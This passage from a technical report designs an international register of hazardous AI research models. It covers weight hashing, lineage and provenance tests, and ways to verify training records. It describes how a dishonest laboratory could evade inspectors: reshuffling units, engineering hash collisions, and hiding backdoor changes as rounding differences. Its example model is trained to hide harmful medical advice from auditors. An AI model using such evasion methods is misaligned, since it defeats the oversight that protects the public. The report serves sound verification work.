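Quantization defeats every method in the table unless the laboratory also declares the quantized version or can repeat the conversion. A determined cheat can also change the tensors while keeping the model mathematically equivalent. For example, one layer of the 14-billion-weight model has 13,824 internal units, and their order is arbitrary. Shuffling them and rearranging the neighbouring matrices to match changes the tensors, but the model still computes the same function, apart from tiny rounding differences.

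The most useful combination is probably a canonical format with a hash for each tensor, and separate entries for adapters. The tensor hashes can be the leaves of a Merkle tree, so one root still identifies the model, and the full list for a model with 600 tensors is under 20 kilobytes. This would remove most accidental mismatches, so inspectors would have fewer files to investigate and better reasons to investigate them, but it would not stop anyone who wanted to evade the register.

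### When a hash function grows old

All of this depends on two properties of the hash function. Preimage resistance means that nobody can find a file that has a given hash. Collision resistance means that nobody can find any two different files with the same hash. Collision resistance matters most for a register because the laboratory chooses the files it declares. If it could make a harmless model and a dangerous one with the same hash, it could declare the harmless one and keep the other.

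Finding a collision is also easier than finding a preimage. Philippe and colleagues write that a brute-force search on a hash of n bits takes about 2<sup>n/2</sup> attempts to find a collision and 2<sup>n</sup> to find a preimage. For SHA-256, that means 2<sup>128</sup> and 2<sup>256</sup> attempts. A computer that tried 10<sup>21</sup> files a second would need about ten billion years to find a collision.

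Hash functions fail when mathematicians find faster ways to produce collisions. SHA-1, an older function with a 160-bit hash, should have required 2<sup>80</sup> attempts for a collision. *SHA-256 Collision Attack with Programmatic SAT* (2024) recounts that in 2005 researchers described an attack that needed at most 2<sup>69</sup>. In 2017, another team produced two different PDF documents with the same SHA-1 hash. By 2020, Leurent and Peyrin could start with two different files of their choice and add data to both until the hashes agreed, which is what a dishonest laboratory would need to do with two models.

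Phasing out SHA-1 has taken even longer than breaking it did. In 2015 NIST, the American standards agency, told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 wherever collisions mattered, but allowed them to check old signatures with it (NIST, 2022). It later set a deadline of the end of 2030 for dropping SHA-1 altogether, though it expects that people may still need it after that to handle older records. An inspectorate would have the same problem with old declarations.

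SHA-256 is much more secure. It mixes each block in 64 steps, and researchers measure progress by attacking versions with fewer steps. For over a decade, the best collision attack reached 31 steps. *Free State Words, Claws and Lists* (Porechna, Benisek and colleagues, 2026) reports that one team produced an actual collision at 36 steps in 2026, and presents a new attack on 39 steps that would take the equivalent of about 2<sup>98.7</sup> hash computations. Nobody has run that attack in full, and Porechna and colleagues consider the full function's security margin substantial. Still, attacks advanced by eight steps in a year after a decade without progress, which is a good reason to plan for a replacement.

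On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms in their joint statement, but said that NIST's post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. One of those standards builds signatures from hash functions and permits SHA-256, which suggests, but does not prove, that SHA-256 is not among the weak algorithms.

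Signatures on manifests deserve more concern, because the signing software commonly uses elliptic-curve keys, an older method that the post-quantum standards will replace. If a signature method failed, the hashes would still identify the files, but a forger could file entries in a laboratory's name. Three days before the statement, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of sensitive networks to move faster. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that readiness now depends on being able to switch algorithms. A register would need the same ability. Users of SHA-1 had twelve years between the first serious attack and the first collision, but AI models are now finding such flaws, so the next warning may be much shorter.

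Switching to the second hash function is mostly simple, but each laboratory would have to hash its files again because an old hash can't be converted into a new one. It must do this before collisions become practical. After that, a laboratory could make two files with the same old hash and re-register the dangerous one. Entries made long before the break would remain fairly trustworthy, because finding a different file that matches an existing hash is harder than making two files that match each other.

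Deleted models cannot be rehashed with a new function, because no file remains. The inspectorate could protect their entries by hashing the old register with the new function and publishing the result with a date, which would prove that nobody rewrote the entries later. A better precaution is to require two hash functions from the start. Philippe and colleagues note that a suitable combination stays secure as long as either function does, so each side could nominate one it trusts. The United States might choose SHA-256 and China its own standard, SM3, but the two have similar designs, so pairing either with a function such as SHA-3 would be safer. A second 256-bit hash adds 32 bytes to an entry, and a laboratory can compute both hashes in one pass over the file.

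## Declaring and testing which model a model was made from

The model in entry HRM-0164 differs from the laboratory's base model by only one short fine-tuning run, but the two models' hashes have nothing in common. The register connects them only because the laboratory filled in the base-model field. A model with a longer history needs a lineage entry instead, listing every step from the base model to the present one. No law requires such a list, and the EU's form covers only the parent models' names. Inspectors would also need a way to check the list. Researchers have developed several tests that would help, mostly for disputes over licences and copying.

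### What a lineage entry records

Each step in the lineage needs the parent's hash, the kind of change and the step's place in the order. If the laboratory trained HRM-0164 further to hide its harmful advice from auditors and then quantized the result, the lineage entry for the final file would have three lines.

| Step | Parent | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General model, hash 3b70e6f1… | Fine-tuning of all weights on harmful medical answers |
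| 2 | HRM-0164, hash 9f2c41d0… | Fine-tuning of all weights to hide the harmful advice |
| 3 | Result of step 2, hash e7150c9a… | Quantization from 16 bits to eight |

The order matters because a model can pass its faults to its descendants but not to its ancestors. If the run in step 2 added a dangerous ability, the inspectorate should review the results of steps 2 and 3 but does not need to review HRM-0164. If testers discover that the general model can help someone make a pathogen, all 400 entries need review, and a search for its hash would list them in seconds. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe et al., 2026) cites a finding that hostile prompts developed on a base model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts developed on unrelated models. It also cites a method for finding backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour) that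 works less well without the base model's weights, so an inspector looking for a backdoor would need to know which base model to ask for.

A declaration needs to include the parent model's hash even when the parent is an ordinary model with no entry of its own, because one name can refer to several checkpoints, as "gpt-oss" did.

Many declared lineages will not trace back to the original model. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, found that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face lack information about their heritage. Where the information exists, the uploader supplied it and nobody checked it. A laboratory that downloads such a model can declare the hash of the file it downloaded and mark everything earlier as unknown, which is better than guessing.

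### A test that needs only the model's answers

Fine-tuning usually leaves most of a model's behaviour unchanged, so a fine-tuned model tends to continue an ordinary sentence as its parent model would. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) uses this similarity in a test that needs no access to the weights. The tester gives both models the same sentence openings, such as "The bright star known as Antares was visible even from", and compares each model's most likely next token. The share of openings for which the two tokens match is μ.

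A high μ proves little by itself, because unrelated models often agree too. Among the smaller pretrained models in the study, the average pair agreed on about a third of the openings, and the medium and large versions of GPT-2 agreed on 64%. The tester therefore compares the suspected child with control models as well, which resemble the suspected parent but cannot be the child's ancestors. The child must agree with the suspected parent more often than with any control, by a larger margin than chance would explain.

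Suppose an inspector uses 3,000 openings, and the child matches its declared parent on 55% of them and the closest control on 50%. If the true rates were equal, the gap between the measured rates would have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The observed gap of five points is 3.9 standard errors. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about once in 20,000 tests, so the declared parent passes. A gap of at least one point would occur by chance more than a fifth of the time, so a declared parent with only a one-point gap would fail.

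Comparing the parent with ten controls creates ten chances of a false positive, so the test uses the Holm-Bonferroni correction to keep the overall risk at 5%. It sorts the ten probabilities and requires the smallest to be below 0.5%, the next below 0.56%, and so on up to 5% for the largest. The test confirms the parent only if all ten pass.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the method on two collections of public models, more than 600 in total. One contained ten well-known base models of one to four billion weights and ten fine-tuned versions of each. The other contained 531 smaller models, some with only about 30 million weights, and 383 known parent-child pairs. The candidates for each parent were all the base models in the collection. With 3,000 openings, 90% to 95% of the parents the test named were correct (its precision). It found 89% of the true parents in the first collection and 82%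 in the second (its recall).

Using more openings raised recall but lowered precision, because the test also picked up weak resemblances between models that merely had similar training. The choice of controls mattered even more. With four random controls, precision fell to 55% in the first collection and below 10% in the second, where a specialised medical or programming model might have no comparable control.

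A declaration makes testing easier because it names the parent in advance. When Nikolić and colleagues tested named parents, recall stayed the same and precision came close to 100%. However, they chose the false parents at random, whereas a laboratory that wanted to hide a powerful base model would name a similar but weaker one. Inspectors should therefore include every plausible alternative among the controls, especially stronger models from the same family, though they can't include a base model they don't know exists.

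At 85% recall, the test would confirm about 340 of the invented laboratory's 400 true parentage claims and leave about 60 unconfirmed. The failures would probably cluster, because the ten checkpoints from one run resemble one another. An inspector might be unable to confirm any checkpoint from six experiments, which could easily look like deceit. A failed test is therefore only a reason to inquire further. The 85% figure is also a rough guide, since the study included no models close to 70 billion weights. Training on three million tokens probably changes a model less than many public fine-tunes do, so the test might confirm more of the laboratory's claims.

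### Prompt formats and shared mistakes

Whether the test works can depend on the format of the prompts. Chat software wraps each question in a template that marks whose turn it is and may add standing instructions, while base models usually take plain text. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, repeated the Nikolić test on 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a related pair scores higher than an unrelated one. The AUC was 0.556, little better than chance, with each model's usual format and 0.988 with plain text throughout. An inspector can choose plain text when running the model on the laboratory's machines, but not when limited to a finished chat service.

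Zhang and colleagues designed their own method, Stemma, for the harder case. It uses 40 multiple-choice questions that the source model consistently gets wrong, preferably with an answer that an unrelated model rarely gives. Scholars similarly trace the descent of manuscripts through shared errors, which two scribes are unlikely to make independently. In one example, a fine-tuned descendant gave the source model's answer to 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated model did so for ten.

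Stemma detected 87.8% of related pairs at a threshold that let through 1% of unrelated ones. That false-match rate is low enough for checking one declared parent but too high for searching many possible parents. If an inspector compared each of the 400 models with 50 unrelated base models, the 20,000 comparisons would produce about 200 false matches. Zhang and colleagues advise against using the score as the sole basis for attribution or enforcement.

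### Which of two related models came first

A high similarity score can't establish which of two models is the parent, because resemblance is the same in both directions. The invented laboratory's 400 models would also resemble one another because they share a base, so a test could easily match HRM-0164 with a checkpoint from another experiment.

Ogawa and colleagues use training examples to work out which model came from which. Fine-tuning raises the probability a model assigns to its training examples, and the model's children inherit much of that increase. Suppose a laboratory trains a base model on mathematics and then trains the result on translation. From the mathematics model to the translation model, only the translation examples become more likely. From the base model to the translation model, both sets become more likely, which suggests a missing step. From the translation model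 back to the mathematics model, the translation examples become less likely. A program scores every possible parent on this pattern and picks the family tree with the highest total.

The team built 25 small trees, most of them with seven models. Two versions of the method chose the right parent 74% and 84% of the time, against 17% for a random guess in a seven-model tree. When the team used similar examples that the models had not been trained on, the figures fell to 56% and 50%. Inspectors could therefore confirm an honest lineage much more easily if the laboratory let them use its actual training examples. The method also assumes that the collection includes every model in the tree, which inspectors can't rely on when checking whether a laboratory left a model out.

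### Comparing the weights themselves

Inspectors who are allowed to use the model files can get much stronger evidence. Training starts from random weights, so unit 500 in a layer of one model is no more likely to resemble unit 500 than any other unit in the same layer of a model that started separately, even if both learned from the same data. Fine-tuning changes the units but not their positions. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on this. A program pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether the paired units occupy the same positions. If the models are unrelated, the pairing is a random shuffle, so the program can calculate exactly how often chance would produce the observed agreement. It then combines the results from all the layers.

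Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same seven-billion-weight design. The test separated all 69 related pairs from all 141 unrelated ones. For the related pairs, the probability of a chance match was at most about 2 × 10<sup>-308</sup>, the smallest number the software could handle. One of these models had received 750 billion tokens of further training, 250,000 times as many as HRM-0164. A measure based on the models' answers did worse, rating one descendant of Llama 2 as less similar to it than two models with separate origins.

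The exact calculation assumes that nobody has rearranged the weights since training. Zhu and colleagues also designed a more robust test, which does not produce an exact probability but still gave extremely low values for every related pair. It can compare models of different sizes and find copied parts. For example, it identified which layers of an eight-billion-weight Llama model the layers of a three-billion-weight version came from.

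Adapters allow an even simpler check. If a laboratory has merged an adapter into a base model, subtracting the base matrix W from the merged matrix W + BA leaves BA, whose rank can't exceed the adapter's rank r. The published 14-billion-weight model organism with a rank-1 adapter should therefore differ from its base in one matrix, and that difference should have rank 1, apart from rounding. The difference between two such models made separately from the same base can have rank 2 at most. A full fine-tune usually leaves a difference of much higher rank.

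Horwitz and colleagues use this property to rebuild family trees of models fine-tuned with adapters. For full fine-tunes, they use the ordinary distance between weights. To tell which of two linked models is the parent, they measure the kurtosis of the weights, which is high when a set of numbers contains many extreme values. Kurtosis tends to rise while a model learns general skills and fall during fine-tuning. On a collection of over 500 image models, they recovered between 83% and 100% of the links with the right direction. The lowest figure came from a mixture of adapters and full fine-tunes, which a busy laboratory is likely to have. Language models may be no harder, since Ogawa and colleagues used weight distances to recover every link in their own trees, although they did not recover the directions.

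Checking the 400 models against their declared base takes 400 comparisons, while comparing all of them with one another takes 79,800. Reading both files in full for each of those 79,800 comparisons would take more than eight months on a disk that reads one gigabyte per second. *modelDNA* (2026) uses samples of the weights instead, which would make such a search more practical. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) addresses the finer question of whether two models share a base or only belong to the same series, by comparing patterns in their weight matrices.

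### Evidence from the order of training

A model memorizes the later parts of its training data slightly better than the earlier parts. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use this as evidence that one model was made from another. They measure the probability that the suspected descendant assigns to each of a set of the base model's training examples, and check whether these probabilities rise with the examples' position in the training order. If the base model's developers shuffled their data, an unrelated model can show this pattern only by chance, however similar its own training data was.

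The effect is tiny, but there are many examples to measure. A correlation of 0.01 across a million examples is ten standard errors from zero. The team tested over 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 billion to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the result would occur by chance less than about once in 100 million tries. In three of the weakest cases, the fine-tuned model had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so erasing the evidence may damage the model.

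The test also revealed an error in a public model's documentation. Developers describe pythia-2.8b-deduped, which many researchers use, as trained on a dataset without duplicates. But the model's memorization matched the order of the training data in the version with duplicates, and the probability of such a match by chance was about 10<sup>-60</sup>. Nobody seems to have gained from the error. A register of several thousand models would surely contain similar errors, and inspectors should expect to correct entries without accusing anybody.

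The main limitation is that the inspector needs the parent's training data in its original order, which few developers release. A company that made both models may have it. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a reluctant developer could disclose the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

### Quantization, pruning and disguise

Quantization barely affects comparisons of weights, because rounding changes each weight only slightly. When Horwitz and colleagues included quantized versions of half their models, accuracy fell by less than 1%.

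Tests based on answers are less predictable. In *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) gave models the same token twice and recorded what came next, for thousands of tokens. An eight-bit copy agreed with the original on 90% of them, but a four-bit copy agreed on only 1% or 18%, depending on how finely the rounding was adjusted to the weights. Running the same weights at a different numerical precision changed between 2% and 80% of the answers. These unusual inputs produce many near-ties between possible next tokens, so answers to ordinary questions are probably more stable. Stemma still detected most related pairs in a collection that included seven quantized models, three of them at four bits. Inspectors should nevertheless fix both the prompts and the numerical precision before comparing answers.

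Pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller, can do more damage to a fingerprint. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that one older weight-based fingerprint showed almost no resemblance between Llama 2 and its pruned descendants. Another scored below 0.58 in every case, where 1 is a perfect match. Horwitz and colleagues' method lost only 4% of its accuracy after they pruned 90% of the weights. This is probably because they set individual weights to zero, which leaves the others in position, while removing whole units moves them.

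Nearly all of these figures come from models whose makers were not trying to hide which model they started from. Disguising a model's origin lowers detection rates, so an inspectorate should treat the published rates as upper limits on what it would detect at a dishonest laboratory.

### Fingerprints that the register could store

Most of these tests require access to both models. If the laboratory has deleted the parent, inspectors can use only what the register already holds, and an exact hash won't match a modified copy. Yang and Chen (2025), in *Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping*, propose a hash for image-recognition networks that they compute from the distribution of the weights and the network's structure, so that a pruned or fine-tuned copy gets a similar hash. Two models count as related if their hashes differ by less than a set amount.

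Such strings could guide an inspector to entries worth examining, but the error rates would have to be very low. Yang and Chen describe an earlier method that detected over 98% of copies and wrongly flagged 3% of unrelated models. In a register of 10,000 models from many laboratories, a 3% false-match rate would produce about 300 false matches for every unknown file.

Laboratories could instead plant a fingerprint, a recognisable response, in a base model before making other models from it. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports planted fingerprints that survived quantization and, in most of the models tested, further fine-tuning. Researchers may reasonably object to altering a model whose behaviour they want to study. Planting fingerprints also doesn't help with models that already exist.

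### Merged models

Developers often combine fine-tuned models by averaging their weights. The merged model has several parents, so its lineage no longer forms a tree, and its entry must list every parent with its share of the average. Ogawa and colleagues exclude merged models from their method. Horwitz and colleagues report only a preliminary experiment on identifying both parents.

A merge is nevertheless easy to verify if the laboratory declares the parents. In the simplest kind, the merged weights are M = αA + (1 − α)B, where A and B are the parents' weights and α is A's share. Then M − B = α(A − B), so every weight on which the parents differ should give the same α, apart from rounding. There are billions of weights and only one unknown, so a false claim would be obvious. As with adapters, the inspector could also repeat the merge and compare hashes.

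Without a declared parent, the inspector has to guess which models to test as possible parents. *modelDNA* attempts to break merged models down into their sources, but a program can only recognise a source whose weights or fingerprint someone has given it. The safest rule would require a new entry for any merge with a hazardous parent, however small that parent's share, until the laboratory has tested whether the fault survived.

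### Distilled models

Distillation leaves even less evidence of a model's origin. A developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can pick up the teacher's abilities and faults without inheriting any of its weights. Zhu and colleagues count a student and teacher as independent if their training started from separate random weights, so their tests would correctly report no relationship even if the student had learned all of the teacher's dangerous abilities.

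Stemma's 87.8% detection rate is not evidence that it can identify the teacher of a distilled model. The benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used includes six distilled models, but it classes each as a relative of the base model that supplied its starting weights. For example, the correct answer for a Mistral model trained on a DeepSeek model's outputs is Mistral. However, Yang and Chen report recognising distilled image networks, so some students may keep a detectable resemblance to their teachers.

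HRM-0164 is partly a case of distillation, because another AI model wrote the 6,000 harmful answers it was trained on. The entry doesn't identify that model. A lineage entry should list teachers separately from parents. It should give a teacher's hash if the laboratory has the files, or the provider, version and dates if the laboratory used a commercial service. An inspector would have to look for evidence of the teacher in the training data and the laboratory's records, because the student's weights may contain none.

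## Declaring training data and checking the training record

The entry for HRM-0164 describes its training data as 6,000 medical questions with subtly harmful answers and gives a hash of the dataset. An inspector can't tell from this whether the laboratory trained the model on those 6,000 examples alone or added 2,000 worse ones. Inspectors could find out by repeating some or all of the training, if the laboratory kept a good enough record. Computer scientists developed this kind of check mainly to settle who trained a model and whether published results were genuine, and no agreement in force requires it.

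### How much to declare about the data

A laboratory could describe its data at four levels of detail, each more revealing than the one before.

| Declared | Example for HRM-0164 | What inspectors can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Harmful medical advice | Decide how urgently to visit |
| Sources | A public set of questions; answers from a named AI model, with the instructions it received | Trace the sources and ask the model's provider for its logs |
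| Dataset hash | c4186fa2… | Confirm that a dataset they see later is the declared one |
| Dataset | All 6,000 questions and answers | Read it and repeat the training |

A declaration that gives only the category of training data is so vague that inspectors could hardly ever prove it false. A full source list can be dangerous because it can include the instructions for writing the harmful answers, which anyone could use to produce a fresh set. It is probably most sensible to record the category, the general type of source and the dataset's hash in the register, and to keep the dataset at the laboratory, where inspectors can read it.

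A dataset hash is as fragile as a hash of weights, since one extra space changes it. The laboratory should therefore hash the data exactly as the training program reads it, in the same order. It could also hash each example separately and join the hashes in a Merkle tree. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes this for whole training collections. The laboratory could then prove that one example belongs to the declared dataset without revealing the others. The tree can't prove that the laboratory used no other data, because it covers only what the laboratory put into it.

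### The code, settings and seeds

The same 6,000 examples can produce very different models. At each training step, the program adjusts the weights slightly to fit a small batch of examples, and a setting called the learning rate controls the size of the adjustment. Most programs also keep running averages of earlier changes, called the optimizer state, to steady the process. The program usually shuffles the examples using random numbers generated from a starting number called a seed.

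To repeat a run, an inspector needs all of these, along with the base model, the software versions and the type of chip. All but the base model are small files or short strings. A laboratory could list them in a manifest and file the manifest's hash with the declaration.

### Replaying part of a run

Experiment 17 saved ten checkpoints, so each segment between two checkpoints covers 600 examples. Inspectors could check one segment as follows:

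1. Before training, the laboratory files hashes of the base model, dataset, code and settings.
2. During training, it saves each checkpoint together with the optimizer state and files their hashes.
3. After the run, the inspectors choose a segment at random, say from checkpoint 3 to checkpoint 4.
4. The laboratory produces checkpoint 3, its optimizer state and the next 600 examples, and the inspectors check them against the filed hashes.
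5. The inspectors run the declared code on these files and compare the result with checkpoint 4, which is HRM-0164.

The laboratory has to file everything before the inspectors choose which segment to check, because if it knew the segment in advance, it would need an honest record of only that segment. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes an early version of this idea, which used a hash tree so that the developer had to disclose only the batches the verifier picked.

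Checkpoints are large and awkward to store. A common optimizer keeps two numbers for every weight, which at four bytes each comes to 560 gigabytes for the laboratory's model, four times the size of the model itself. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a system that limits storage by recording a single Merkle root for the checkpoints from each pass through the data, then keeping only the segments drawn for checking.

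The replay also needs a computer that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest a data centre that every party considers secure enough not to leak what inspectors run there. They call this "a tall order". *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* has a similar plan, which uses computers cut off from all networks and random samples from records that the developer has already committed to. Both proposals mainly concern large computing facilities, but replaying one small segment would need much less equipment.

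### Rounding errors and tolerance

An honest laboratory may fail to reproduce its own checkpoint exactly, because computers round numbers, which can make the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. At the 32-bit precision common in training, adding 1 to a billion gives a billion, because rounding discards the 1. Subtracting a billion then leaves 0. If the computer subtracts the billion before adding the 1, it gets 1.

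AI chips split each long sum among thousands of small processors, and different chips split it differently. *OPEN-1B* (2026) therefore distinguishes determinism, which means getting the same result every time on one machine, from reproducibility, which means getting the same bits on different machines. A laboratory can usually achieve determinism with the right settings. Changing the type of chip or the software version can still change the result, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026).

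The traditional answer is a tolerance. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use a measure from earlier work that compares the replay error with how far the weights moved during the segment. If W<sub>3</sub> and W<sub>4</sub> are the declared checkpoints and R is the inspectors' result, the measure is

error = ‖R − W<sub>4</sub>‖ / ½(‖R − W<sub>3</sub>‖ + ‖W<sub>4</sub> − W<sub>3</sub>‖)

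where ‖ ‖ means the ordinary distance between two sets of weights. Suppose both the original training and the replay moved the weights a distance of 10, and ended 0.1 apart. The error is 1%, so the segment passes if the tolerance is 2%. So would a checkpoint that ended 0.19 away because somebody had tampered with it.

A tighter tolerance would catch more tampering but lead to more false accusations against honest laboratories. The measure also reduces billions of weights to a single distance, and a small distance doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss small changes to the weights, which someone could use to insert a backdoor. *Hawkeye* (2026) warns that a dishonest provider might disguise harmful changes as rounding differences.

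Exact replay avoids the problem but slows computation somewhat. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a speed penalty of about 20% on matrix multiplication when programmers fix the order of the sums. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang put the total slowdown at 1.6% to 8.2% for a seven-billion-weight model on eight H100 chips. DeepSeek has made the whole training system for its V4 model deterministic, so even a leading developer can do this.

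Inspectors may not have the laboratory's type of chip. *Hawkeye* reproduces the matrix multiplications of several Nvidia chips bit for bit on ordinary processors, if the user knows which chip did the original work. The developers of Open-1B released tools that let anyone audit any step of the model's original training on Nvidia chips, ordinary processors or an Apple computer. A register could reasonably require deterministic settings for hazardous research models, because a 20% delay hardly matters when a run takes minutes. Inspectors could then compare hashes without allowing a tolerance for numerical differences.

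### From proof-of-learning to training witnesses

Researchers began actively studying replay in 2021 with proof-of-learning. A developer that wanted to prove it had trained a model kept checkpoints, a list of the data used between them and supporting information such as the optimizer state. *SciCheck* reports that researchers later found ways to forge such records with less work than honest training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out that developers also had commercial reasons to keep the records private.

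Choi and colleagues took on a harder problem, which they called proof-of-training-data. Proof-of-learning had to resist only cheats who used less computing than the original training, whereas the new method was meant to resist a cheat who used far more, as a government might. They assumed that the verifier could see the data, code and weights, and they didn't claim that their method was provably secure.

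The main defence ties the order of the training examples to the dataset. The program hashes every example, joins the hashes with a short number that the developer chooses, and hashes the result to get the seed that sets this order. If the developer later changes one word of one example, the seed changes, the examples are shuffled into a completely different order, and the saved checkpoints no longer match the declared data.

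Choi and colleagues also found a way to check whether a checkpoint matches the training record. A model fits its most recent training examples best, so an inspector can test each checkpoint on a sample of the examples that supposedly came just before it. With a 1% sample, these tests take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

Choi and colleagues tried this on a model with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens. The memory test showed when the developer had skipped declared examples, but it could not detect undeclared ones, because an inspector doesn't know what to test for. When the team secretly added 5% of computer code to one segment, only the movement of the weights and a replay detected this. They say that their method can miss modest additions confined to a few segments. This gap is serious for hazardous models because about 250 poisoned documents could compromise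 a model of any size, according to research cited by Sharif.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that comes much closer to catching such additions. It records every training step as it happens, with a fingerprint of the weights before and after and a hash of the data. It signs each record, links it to the one before, and immediately replays 1% of the steps. On models of up to two billion weights, it slowed training by at most 19% and used at most 11% more memory. It caught added and omitted data almost every time when the amounts were ones that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model.

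The signatures come from a small, deliberately obscured program on the developer's machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't copy or alter this program. That assumption may be safe with most academic laboratories, but an intelligence agency would have more time and better tools.

Random checks also work less well on short runs. If inspectors replay each step with a probability of 1%, they have less than a 10% chance of catching at least one of ten false steps. Experiment 17 takes 375 steps with 16 examples in each batch, so a 1% check would cover about four of them.

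### Replaying the whole run

Inspectors can repeat a run this short in full. Choi and colleagues dismiss this option for large models because a government would have to use as much computing power on audits as all the developers it audited. Most research fine-tunes are far smaller. Experiment 17 took about 1.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, which 16 H100s would finish in 76 seconds at the rate the draft agreement assumes. Real training is usually several times less efficient, so five or ten minutes is a safer estimate.

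Replaying all 40 experiments at ten minutes each would take less than seven hours, and hashing the 400 checkpoints would add about 16 hours. The inspectors could therefore check the laboratory's whole stock in about a day, without having to rely on picking the right segments to check. The laboratory wouldn't need to store optimizer states, because each replay starts from the base model with a new optimizer state.

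If the replay is exact and the final hash matches, the declared data, code and base model produce that file, so the declaration cannot have omitted another 2,000 examples that changed the weights. Inspectors still have to read the code, since a program described as training could do something else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests requiring a fixed structure, in which each new set of weights must equal the old set plus an adjustment calculated from the training examples. It also suggests using a separate, trusted program for part of the calculation during the replay.

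Inspectors can't learn from a matching hash how the base model's makers trained it. Models trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error, are also harder to check because they generate much of their data during training. The laboratory can save that data for a replay, but it can't fix the order in advance, which Choi and colleagues require. Inspectors would probably still need sampling to check a project as large as OpenAI's worst-case study.

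A successful replay also creates another copy of the hazardous model. The inspectors have to compare it with the declared model, then delete it and account for it like any other copy. This is a good reason to do the replay at the laboratory.

### Proving the training without showing the data

Some laboratories may refuse to show inspectors their data. A zero-knowledge proof would let them prove that they ran a declared calculation on data matching the declared hash, while keeping the data and the weights secret. *zkDL* (2023) presented the first such proof for deep-learning training. The difficulty is the amount of computation needed to produce a proof, since checking one is quick.

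*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports proofs of single steps of adapter training for models of 3 billion to 13 billion weights. Each step used one example and took between 122 and 249 seconds to prove, but less than four seconds to check. The proving time is about a thousand times as long as the training step, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). At the slowest rate, proving 6,000 examples would take 17 days on one chip, not counting the work of committing to the intermediate results. Proving a full fine-tune of a 70-billion-weight model is well beyond what anyone has demonstrated.

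*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a faster system for adapters that takes 17 to 31 seconds per step. It combines the proofs for a whole run into one file of about four megabytes, which a laptop can check in a fifth of a second. Xia and colleagues list no model size for it, so it can't be compared directly with zkLoRA.

These systems use whole-number arithmetic instead of the rounded decimals that AI chips use, so the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the laboratory's file. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have designed a system that would check the chips' own arithmetic and slow training by about 2% to 10%. They estimate that a working prototype is three years away, and their design covers only the original training of ordinary dense models, not fine-tuning. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025)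 notes that most training proofs hide the data but reveal the training procedure. For research models, the procedure may be what the laboratory most wants to protect.

A proof that leaves out the training takes less computation. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), by Liang, Guo and colleagues, the developer commits to a model before an auditor chooses some test text, then proves how well the model scores on it. The main calculations took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-weight model. An inspector could use this to confirm that a declared model behaves as described, but two models trained on different data might get the same score.

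### Records signed during training

A laboratory could also have its training recorded as it happens and show inspectors the signed record. This takes much less computation than replay or a zero-knowledge proof, but inspectors then have to trust whoever signs the record.

Sharif's proposal is an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone can submit to the body that sets internet standards, and it was due to expire on 2 October 2026. The developer signs the root of the dataset's Merkle tree, along with the number of documents and their licences. It then signs a second statement, which contains a hash of the weights and refers to the first, and does the same for any quantized version. Every signature depends on a root key that the developer holds. A developer could sign one dataset, train on another and still produce a chain in which every signature and reference is valid.

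In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) have the training platform do the signing instead. Their prototype produces a bill of materials, a list of everything that went into a model. Engineers upload the data, model and settings, and the platform runs the training, hashes the inputs and results, and signs the list. The extra work adds about 0.4 seconds to each job, however long the training lasts.

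The platform doesn't let engineers run their own code, because that code might tamper with the record. Safety researchers often need to run their own code, and the prototype supports only a few standard tasks. The platform also doesn't check whether the data is poisoned. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer-protection agency could back such a platform. Under a treaty, foreign inspectors would then have to trust the government they were inspecting.

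A trusted execution environment moves that trust to the hardware. This protected part of a processor can sign a statement of which program it ran and on what data. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe two projects of this kind, Atlas and Laminator, but note that researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in such hardware. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that a few companies control the designs. China and the United States might not trust statements signed by each other's chips.

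| Record | What the signature covers | Whom inspectors must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own statement | Hashes of the dataset and weights | The developer |
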